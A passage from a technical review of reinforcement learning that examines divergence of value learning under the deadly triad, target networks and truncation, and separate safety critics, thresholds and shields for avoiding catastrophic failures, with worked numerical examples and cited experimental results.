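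On-policy learning can also diverge. *Learning to Play* suggests it as a response to the deadly triad but notes this risk. Fellows and colleagues point to a known case of this with a nonlinear critic.

### Soft divergence on Atari

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how often deep Q-learning diverges in practice. They clipped rewards to [−1, 1] and used a discount factor of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

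In "Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad", van Hasselt et al. (2018) varied the backup target, the number of steps before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network and the strength of prioritised replay. This gave 336 settings, which they ran three times on each of 57 Atari games, for about 20 million frames per run.

The estimates did not grow without bound in any run, but soft divergence was common. Estimates often rose quickly to more than a million and then fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra parameter.

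| Method | Setting | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | All settings | 61% |
| Q-learning | One-step returns | 94% |
| Q-learning | Ten-step returns | 21% |
| Q-learning | Small networks | 53% |
| Q-learning | Larger networks | 67% |
| Q-learning | Weakest to strongest prioritisation | 52% to 77% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | All settings | 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Any network size | About 10% |
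| Double Q-learning | Weakest to strongest prioritisation | 2% to 23% |

Double Q-learning could help by using a delayed copy of the network or by reducing overestimation, and the comparison of backup targets separates these two effects. The experiments use the version from Double DQN. The inverse version swaps the two networks, choosing the action with the target network and evaluating it with the current critic, which reduces overestimation without holding the target still. It roughly halved the rate of soft divergence. Ordinary Q-learning with a target network was among the most stable methods, along with double Q-learning. Both the delayed copy and the correction for overestimation therefore seem to help.

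Longer returns reduced divergence because they rely less on bootstrapping. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables and so diverge less, but with Q-learning they diverged more. The larger networks still achieved the best scores.

Soft divergence generally went together with poor play. But some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions, ranked by value, stayed in roughly the right order.

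None of these runs had a reward near −1000, so they do not show how often such a large penalty would lead to divergence. The penalty would also make soft divergence harder to detect. If ordinary rewards stay between −1 and 1 and a one-off −1000 ends the episode, true values lie between −1000 and 100, and an estimate of −900 for a safe state would be within that range. In the two-state example, an error that starts at −1 passes −100 after 50 updates and −1000 after 74.

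### How much generalisation is safe

Achiam and colleagues ask when an update brings the whole set of Q values closer to Q*. In their notation, K_ij is the inner product of the gradients for pairs i and j, and ρ_j is pair j's share of the training data. If the inner products stay constant, as they do for a linear critic, two conditions are sufficient. The first, αK_ii ρ_i < 1, prevents overshooting. The second limits generalisation:

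(1 + γ) Σ_{j≠i} |K_ij| ρ_j ≤ (1 − γ) K_ii ρ_i

Both conditions must hold for every pair, and neither contains the reward. At γ = 0.99, the second condition limits the combined influence of all other pairs on a pair's value to 0.5% of the influence of its own updates. Two equally common pairs with gradients of length 1 and an inner product of 0.2 influence each other 40 times as much as this limit allows.

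Achiam and colleagues call the second condition extremely restrictive and note that it may not explain why linear TD learning often works. It is mainly useful for showing what pushes a critic toward instability. The condition is hardest to meet for a rarely sampled state-action pair with many frequently sampled neighbours, such as a pair at the edge of a cliff once the agent has learned to stay away. The condition fails if a pair never appears in the data and its gradient overlaps with that of any pair that does.

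They also measured the inner products in newly initialised networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Deeper networks generalised more strongly across pairs, while width had no clear effect. Networks with ReLU activations, the usual choice, often generalised the most. Networks with sine activations learned quickly but generalised less.

These measurements partly predicted what happened in training. The algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, which cancels spillover within each batch, was stable without a target network when it used sine activations but occasionally diverged with ReLU activations. A lower learning rate stopped the divergence but noticeably reduced performance.

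The algorithm also shortens any update for which the cosine of the angle between the changes in the batch's Q values and their TD errors is too low. A large penalty would weaken this check. If a batch contains one error of −1000, from the fall, and 31 errors of 1, the cosine can still be 0.9999 when only the fall's estimate moves in the right direction.

### Learning as a series of regressions

A target network slows the spread of a penalty but can stabilise learning. While the copy is frozen, the targets do not depend on the current weights, so the learner is solving an ordinary regression problem with a fixed objective. Each refresh starts a new regression, and the sequence of solutions may not converge.

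In the two-state example, a target network does not prevent divergence. If the target network has weight w, the target for the first state is 1.98w, so a critic that fits this target perfectly has 1.98 times the old weight at the next refresh. With a refresh every 10,000 updates, a spilled value of −100 falls below −1000 after just over 30,000 updates, compared with 25 without a target network. As van Hasselt and colleagues note, the target network only slows the divergence.

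A target network can even cause divergence. This can happen if the second state's value is −2w instead of 2w and the learner again updates only the first state. Without a target network, each update at a step size of 0.1 multiplies w by 0.702, so learning converges. With a target network, if the learner fits w fully to each target before refreshing, w is multiplied by −1.98 between refreshes, so the estimates grow and change sign each time. At a step size of 0.1, learning converges if the learner refreshes the target network at least every 10 updates and diverges at longer intervals.

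Other problems need a long interval between target network refreshes. Fellows and colleagues tested Baird's 1995 counterexample, in which all rewards are zero and a linear critic can represent the correct values. The policy under evaluation moves to one particular state and stays there, but the data cover all states equally, so the learner updates that state too rarely. With a step size of 0.01, learning diverged when the target network was refreshed after every update and, more slowly, when it was refreshed every 5 or 10 updates. It converged at intervals of 500 updates or more.

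Their theory explains the difference. It guarantees convergence if these conditions hold:

- The step size is fixed and small enough.
- Each regression has a well-defined minimum.
- Solving the regressions completely, one after another, would shrink the error.
- The learner makes enough updates between refreshes.

The two-state example fails the third condition with both 2w and −2w. If the step size instead falls to zero during training, a target network has no advantage in this analysis, because stability again depends on the ordinary TD update.

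With a fixed step size, the error shrinks only to a level proportional to the step size and the noise in the updates. A 1% chance of a −1000 penalty gives rewards a standard deviation of about 100, so the remaining error can be about a hundred times as large as with rewards whose standard deviation is 1.

Fellows and colleagues also propose a regularisation term that is zero when the critic and its copy agree, so it leaves the TD solutions unchanged. They prove that suitable settings can satisfy the third condition. In the two-state example with 2w, however, no such settings also satisfy the second. If h is the curvature of the regression loss, a completed refresh multiplies w by 1 + 0.98/h, which exceeds 1 for every positive h.

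### Stronger guarantees and their cost

Zhang and colleagues obtain convergence by adding ridge regularisation, which pulls every weight toward zero with strength η and so changes the solution. The learner also limits the size of the weights it copies to the target network. Their proof covers linear critics whose target network moves gradually and much more slowly than the critic. It requires features that are not too large, data that keep covering all state-action pairs, and step sizes that fall to zero. Their results include a version of linear Q-learning whose behaviour policy may change during training.

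Ridge regularisation with coefficient η can stabilise the two-state example. Each completed refresh then multiplies w by 1.98 / (1 + η), so any η above 0.98 makes the error shrink. But regularisation also shrinks the learned estimates of real penalties. With η = 1, a weight trained only on falls worth −1000 settles at −500.

The limit on the weights must also grow with the penalty. For evaluating a fixed policy, Zhang and colleagues require it to exceed ‖r‖ / (2ξ√η) + 1, where ‖r‖ measures the overall size of the rewards and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. With η = 0.01 and ξ = 0.5, the limit must exceed 11 for a single reward of 1 and 10,001 for a single reward of −1000.

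Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022) state in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* that a target network alone does not guarantee stability for Q-learning with a linear critic. They add truncation, which limits the target network's estimates to the largest magnitude that the task allows before using them in a target. For rewards between 0 and 1, this keeps the estimates between −1 / (1 − γ) and 1 / (1 − γ). With this change, they prove that the estimates approach Q* up to an error that depends on how well the features can represent the values. The proof requires data from a policy that keeps trying every action and reaches every state.

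Truncation limits only the bootstrapped value, so a reward of −1000 still enters its own target in full. Clipping the TD error, as DQN does, would also limit the effect of the reward. The truncation limit must be wide enough for the penalty to propagate. On the slope, with a limit of −100, the −1000 at state 1 would reach state 2 as only −99.

The limit stops the estimates from diverging, but a wider limit allows larger errors. Suppose the learner updates the two states in the original example equally often, fits each regression completely and starts from a negative weight. The first state, whose true value is 0, then settles at about −590 with a limit of −1000 and at about −59 with a limit of −100. The size of the penalty therefore determines how wrong the estimates can be.

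Designers combine several of these measures without a proof that covers the whole system. The Lunar Lander experiments by Weissmann and colleagues suggest that the refresh interval still needs tuning for each task.

### Instability without bootstrapping

Removing the triad's self-reinforcing loop does not guarantee stable behaviour. In *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, a 2025 conference paper, Wissmann, Hein and colleagues removed possible causes of instability one at a time. The task was to balance a pole on a cart, using 20,000 transitions collected by a random policy.

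They started with neural fitted Q iteration, which trains a network on a full set of targets, uses the trained network to compute new targets, and repeats. The second version computed the targets by simulating the current policy in a learned model of the cart, so there was no bootstrapping. The third version replaced the learned model with the true equations of motion, which also removed model errors. An iteration counted as successful if its policy kept the pole up for at least 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting states.

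| Source of the targets | Successful iterations |
|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 3.8% |
| Simulation in a learned model | 23.1% |
| Simulation with the true equations | 28% |

Removing bootstrapping made the largest difference, but 72% of iterations failed even with nearly exact targets. In one run, the policy balanced the pole from every starting state at iteration 18 and collapsed at iteration 19.

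Wissmann and colleagues then retrained networks on the same saved targets from 100 random starting points. The resulting policies still differed greatly in quality. They attribute this to jumps in the true Q values, which they found by computing those values at 10,000 closely spaced pole angles. A tiny change in the angle could change the rest of the episode and therefore the return. The network smoothed over these jumps, so the wrong action sometimes got the highest estimated value. Adding random moves to the policy shrank the jumps but did not remove them.

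This task had no catastrophe penalty. Each step gave a reward of at most 1, and a fall only ended the episode. If one angle leads to a fall after 50 steps and a neighbouring angle leads to none, the fall lowers the return by at most about 60 at a discount factor of 0.99. A penalty of −1000 would lower it by about 605 more, making the jump in value between the two angles eleven times as large, while the differences between two safe actions would stay the same. Errors from smoothing over the jump might then reverse the order of actions more often, although nobody has tested this in the cart-pole experiment.

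The networks' training and validation errors did not predict which policies would work. A stable loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a critic ranks actions correctly near a catastrophe. Running each saved policy in simulation tests it more directly and can identify a good policy before a later iteration replaces it.

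## Learning catastrophe risk in a separate value function

Much of the trouble described so far arises because a single critic combines a penalty of −1000 and ordinary rewards of about 1 in one value estimate. The main structural alternative leaves the penalty out of the reward and trains a second critic, usually called a safety critic, to estimate the discounted chance of a catastrophe. The agent then uses both critics to pick an action.

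### A target between 0 and 1

Let c be 1 if a step causes the catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The safety critic's TD target is

y = c + (1 − c) γ R(s′, a′)

where R(s, a) is the estimated risk and a′ is the next action under the policy that the critic describes. Stepping off the edge has a target of exactly 1, and every other target is a discounted probability. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use almost the same target. They attach c to the unsafe state instead of the step into it, which multiplies every earlier value by one more factor of γ.

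For the corridor agent with an exploration rate of 0.1, the two kinds of critic learn these state values:

| Distance | Penalty in the reward | Safety critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −52.6 | 0.053 |
| 2 | −2.7 | 0.003 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.0001 |

Each risk is the earlier value divided by −1000. Averaging and discounting work the same way at any scale, so learning risk separately does not change which states it reaches or how quickly. With one-step targets and a periodic refresh, risk still reaches state 10 on the slope only after nine refreshes.

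The second critic can have its own discount factor, though. At state 100 on the slope, the risk is 0.37 with γ = 0.99 and 0.91 with γ = 0.999. A designer can therefore give a distant catastrophe more weight without changing how the agent values distant rewards.

### What the split protects

Take the risky action that gives +1 in 99% of cases and −1000 in 1%. The reward critic now learns 0.99 and the safety critic learns 0.01. A weight of 1000 on the risk recovers the true value:

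0.99 − 1000 × 0.01 = −9.01

With separate critics, no TD error exceeds 1. The Huber loss with a threshold of 1 made a single critic underestimate the catastrophe, but for errors of this size it equals the squared loss and no longer distorts the average. If the two critics share no layers, a fall also does not change the reward estimates of safe states. Rescaling a single critic's targets would shrink the penalty too, but it would shrink the ordinary rewards by the same factor.

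For a fixed policy, the reward value minus 1000 times the risk equals the value a single critic would learn. While the policy is improving, both critics must use the same next action. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 and is fatal, while another gives 0 and is safe. If the reward critic backs up the highest reward and the safety critic backs up the lowest risk, their combined estimate for the state is a reward of 10 with no risk, which neither action provides.

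### Errors that the weight brings back

The agent still multiplies the estimated risk by 1000 when it compares actions, so an error of 0.01 in that estimate shifts the comparison by 10 points, enough to cancel the reward for stepping into state 1.

Spillover and leakage are also the same size as before. In the linear example, a safety critic trained only on falls would estimate the safe pair's risk at 0.2, and multiplying that by the weight gives the earlier error of 200.

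Rare events are still as hard to estimate as they were for the critics that underestimated cost. Small risks also add little to the loss. If the critic outputs 0 at state 2, the squared error is under 0.00001, so training does little to correct the output, even though the weighted error is 2.7 points.

### Choosing a threshold or a weight

A designer can reject every action whose risk exceeds a threshold, instead of weighting the risk. Either rule can accept an action that the other rejects, as these three actions show. The alternative in each case is a safe action worth 0.

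| Gain | Risk | Weight of 1000 | Threshold of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | Rejected (−40) | Allowed |
| 10 | 0.5% | Chosen (+5) | Allowed |
| 100 | 6% | Chosen (+40) | Rejected |

Srinivasan and colleagues' agent samples several actions, discards those whose estimated risk is above a threshold, and chooses among the rest. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. In a navigation task with noisy movement, a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent walked round the pits, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on a cart-pole task, where high risk thresholds let the agent explore more of the state space but made exploration far less safe.

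A threshold on discounted risk does not limit the actual chance of a catastrophe. On the slope, a fall is certain from every state, but at distance 300 the discounted risk is 0.0495, which is below a threshold of 0.05. With a safety discount of 0.9, the discounted risk would be below that threshold at every distance of 30 or more.

Rejecting actions also changes the policy whose risk the critic should estimate. For the exploring agent in the corridor, stepping from state 2 into state 1 has a risk of 0.052, so a threshold of 0.05 rules it out. The same threshold also rules out stepping off the edge, so an agent that obeys it never falls. The true risk at state 1 is then 0, and stepping into it is harmless.

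Srinivasan and colleagues train the safety critic only on recent episodes, in which the agent already obeyed the risk threshold. They point out that data from earlier, riskier policies would keep its risk estimates too high.

Srinivasan and colleagues first trained agents where failures were tolerable, then moved them to a harder version of the task. In navigation, the agent fell in 1% of cases. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4, and plain soft actor-critic fell about three times as often. When a robot hand had to turn a cube, the method dropped the cube least but performed worse than soft actor-critic, which they describe as excess caution.

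Their safety proof assumes an accurate critic, data that cover the new task and a safe action in every safe state. It also assumes that any step that can cause failure does so with probability above the threshold. If the threshold is 5%, an action with a 1% chance of catastrophe violates this assumption.

### Overestimating risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, bias the safety critic upward to guard against missing data. They add a term to its loss that raises the risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the risk of actions in the replay buffer. In a table, minimising this loss with fixed targets gives

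estimate = target + w (π(a|s) / μ(a|s) − 1)

where w is the weight of the extra term, π is the current policy and μ(a|s) is the action's share of the recorded data in that state. With w = 0.1, an action that the policy chooses half the time but that makes up a tenth of the data gets an extra risk of 0.4. This happens whether or not the action is dangerous. The surcharge fades as the agent collects data with its current policy, because the ratio approaches 1, but an agent that rejects the action never collects those data.

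The threshold adjusts itself during training:

threshold = (1 − γ)(χ − recent failure rate)

where χ is the failure probability that the designer accepts. With γ = 0.99, χ = 10% and a recent failure rate of 4%, the threshold is 0.0006. By the exploring agent's risk values, this would keep it at least three steps from the cliff. If the recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold is negative, no action passes, and the agent takes the least risky of its candidates.

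Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than earlier safe-exploration methods, across five simulated robot domains. They also prove a limit on the failure probability after each policy update, but one of its terms is

√(2δ) γ ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits how much the policy may change and ε_C is the largest average change in risk in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, this term is about 140. A limit above 1 says nothing about a probability, so the guarantee is useful only for extremely small policy updates or shorter horizons.

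### Penalties for needing a correction

A safety filter can replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one instead of rejecting it. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, analyse a side effect they call action aliasing. Suppose the filter allows steering angles of up to 5°. Requests for 10° and 30° both become 5° and earn the same reward, so the agent cannot learn from the reward that 10° was closer to safe.

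A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the correction. At 0.1 per degree, the two requests receive penalties of 0.5 and 2.5. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work, including experiments on real quadrotors, in which proportional penalties often outperformed constant penalties or none. They propose a similar penalty for designs that build the filter into the policy, and find that with it these designs can match or outperform those that treat the filter as part of the environment.

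A separate penalty critic can learn these penalties. Its target is the current correction plus the discounted estimate of later corrections, which can exceed 1. At γ = 0.99, a correction of 5° at every step adds up to 500°, or 50 points with a weight of 0.1. If the weight were ten times as large, every error in the penalty critic would affect the policy update ten times as much, so the weight affects the stability of training as well as the agent's caution.

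### Shielding whole manoeuvres

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, estimate the safety of options, which are multi-step behaviours such as driving to the next intersection. Their critic learns the probability that an option finishes safely, so 1 is good and 0 is bad. Its target is

y = P(safe | s, a) [β + (1 − β) P̂(safe | s′, o)]

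where P(safe | s, a) is the safety of the current step, β is the probability that option o ends at s′, and P̂ is the critic's estimate for the rest of the option. For an option with three steps that are each 90% safe, the values from last to first are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The end of the option takes the place of a discount factor, and a violation need not end the episode.

The critic does not account for anything that happens after the option ends. On the slope, an option that stops at state 3 would count as perfectly safe, even though the fall is three steps away.

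In this design, the shield uses no threshold, but multiplies the policy's probability for each option by that option's safety and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two options are equally likely and have safeties of 0.99 and 0.01, the agent picks the dangerous one 1% of the time. When every option is dangerous, the choice depends on the ratios between tiny safeties, so the network has to represent them accurately. Ascari and colleagues compute the output as σ(z)ᵏ, where σ squashes the network's raw output z into the range from 0 to 1. A probability of one in a million then needs z ≈ −3.4 with k = 4, compared with −13.8 with k = 1.

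The transform helps when the probability of safety is small, but when catastrophe is rare, that probability is close to 1. At state 3 of the corridor, the risk is 0.00014 and the safety is 0.99986, and k = 4 moves the required output from 8.9 to 10.3, which is more extreme. Applied to the risk itself, the same transform would move the required output from −8.9 to −2.1.

They tested the method in a simulated city where pedestrians block the shortest route in half of the episodes. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and a violation ends the episode. One comparison method used the same options with PPO and subtracted a penalty for each violation. Ascari and colleagues varied only that penalty, with five runs per setting:

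| Penalty | Large map: return | Large map: violations | Small map: return | Small map: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0 | 140 | 0.72 | 112 |
| −0.25 | 0 | 144 | 0.69 | 111 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 147 | 0.68 | 110 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 139 | 0.70 | 104 |
| −0.9 | 0 | 147 | 0.70 | 94 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 145 | 0.68 | 99 |

On the large map, the same learner solved the task without a penalty, but even a penalty worth a tenth of the goal reward reduced its return to zero. An untrained agent probably meets pedestrians far more often than it reaches the goal, which is about 100 steps away, so it estimates that travelling has a negative return. On the small map, where the agent sometimes repeats its last move regardless of the action it chooses, a tenfold increase in the penalty cut violations by only 12%.

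Adjusting the weight during training did not produce a smooth compromise either. On the large map, with a cost limit of zero, the average return fell from 0.61 to 0.41, then 0.20, then 0 as the adjustment was made faster. Each setting had three runs, and the middle values would result if two runs solved the task at the first of these settings and one at the second, while the others failed completely.

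On the large map, the shield had almost no violations when its critic was trained in advance, and 87% fewer than the unshielded agent when the critic was trained alongside the policy. On the small map, it had 99% and 79% fewer violations, respectively, than the agent with the best penalty. It performed the task about as well as the methods that solved each map. But the shield also received correct, noise-free rules for judging each step before the agent took it, which the penalised agent did not, so the gains come from this prior knowledge and the separate critic together.

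### Tracking the worst margin

Some backups do not add up penalties at all. They use a margin g(s), which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failed ones, and carry back the worst margin on the path ahead. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, adapted this idea to TD learning with the discounted safety Bellman equation:

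V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max V(s′) }

where the maximum runs over the agent's actions. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. If it stops now, only the present margin counts.

In the corridor, let the margin be the distance from the edge, and −1 after a fall. On the slope, the values at states 1 and 2 are

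V(1) = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × min(1, −1) = −0.98

V(2) = 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × min(2, −0.98) ≈ −0.95

On the level floor, the agent can walk away from the edge, so the worst margin is the current one and V(d) = d. Moving away from the edge therefore leads to higher values, whereas Q-learning gave every safe state on this floor a value of 0. If the simulator returns the agent to state 3 after each fall, the sum of penalties can reach −33,700, but the worst margin stays at −1 however many times the agent falls.

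Without discounting, the equation may have many solutions. For example, if a safe state has a margin of 1 and leads only to itself, any value up to 1 satisfies V = min(1, V), so TD learning would never correct an estimate of −5. With γ = 0.99, the only solution is 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this discounting makes the backup a contraction, which guarantees that TD learning converges to the unique solution.

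Discounting also makes doomed states harder to distinguish from safe ones. On the slope, a fall is certain from every state, but the value turns positive at distance 14 for γ = 0.99 and at distance 44 for γ = 0.999. Practitioners usually raise γ toward 1 during training.

The one-step version is as slow as ordinary TD learning. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compare it with targets that use the worst margin observed over a random number of steps, 100 on average before truncation. They trained a critic with each method to predict failures of a simulated humanoid robot and measured how much of the possible warning time each critic gave.

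| Task | Warning time, one-step | Warning time, multi-step | Doomed states judged safe, one-step | Doomed states judged safe, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 22% | 100% | 49% | 0.2% |
| Rough ground | 22% | 98% | 60% | 6% |
| Moving obstacles | 23% | 99% | 60% | 6% |

Training lasted only 2,000 gradient steps, so longer training might narrow the gap. On a real robot, the multi-step critic's warning time fell to 81% on flat ground and 74% with thrown balls, while the one-step critic's fell to 62% and 14%.

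Randomness causes a different problem, because a critic that averages over outcomes can rate a risky step as safe. Suppose a step leads to a margin of +1 with 99% probability and otherwise to a fall, with a margin of −1. The average is 0.98, so the critic rates the step as safe. It would do the same for any probability of falling below 50%. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) guards against disturbances by letting an adversary choose the worst one at each step, but its equation still averages over any remaining randomness.

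Their method also merges safety and reward into one value by capping the task value at the safety value. If the safety value is 5, actions with task values of 10 and 20 both get a merged value of about 5, so the designer has to scale the margin to match the task's returns. The method still trains a separate safety critic to supply the cap, and the convergence proof requires that critic to learn faster than the joint one. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations.

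### The case for one reward critic

Adding a second critic to a single-critic agent requires another network, another kind of target and a rule for combining the two estimates. The second critic also has its own learning rate, discount factor and errors, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the two critics' errors interact. Rao and colleagues note that optimising rewards and costs together often destabilises learning because their gradients conflict.

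Using one objective also makes trade-offs consistent. With a penalty of −1000, an immediate 1% risk lowers the expected return by 10 points in every state, so the agent accepts it only for a larger gain. The 5% threshold in the table above allows a 4% risk for a gain of 0.01 but forbids a 6% risk for a gain of 100. No single penalty would produce both decisions. A fixed weight on the risk avoids this inconsistency, but it gives the same preferences as putting the penalty in the reward, so the second critic then helps only with learning.

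This argument assumes that the designer knows how large the penalty for a catastrophe should be. A threshold suits a designer who can't choose a penalty but can say, for example, that a robot may fall in at most one run in a thousand. With a single critic, that designer would have to adjust the penalty by trial and error until the measured failure rate was low enough, and repeat the search whenever the task rewards changed.
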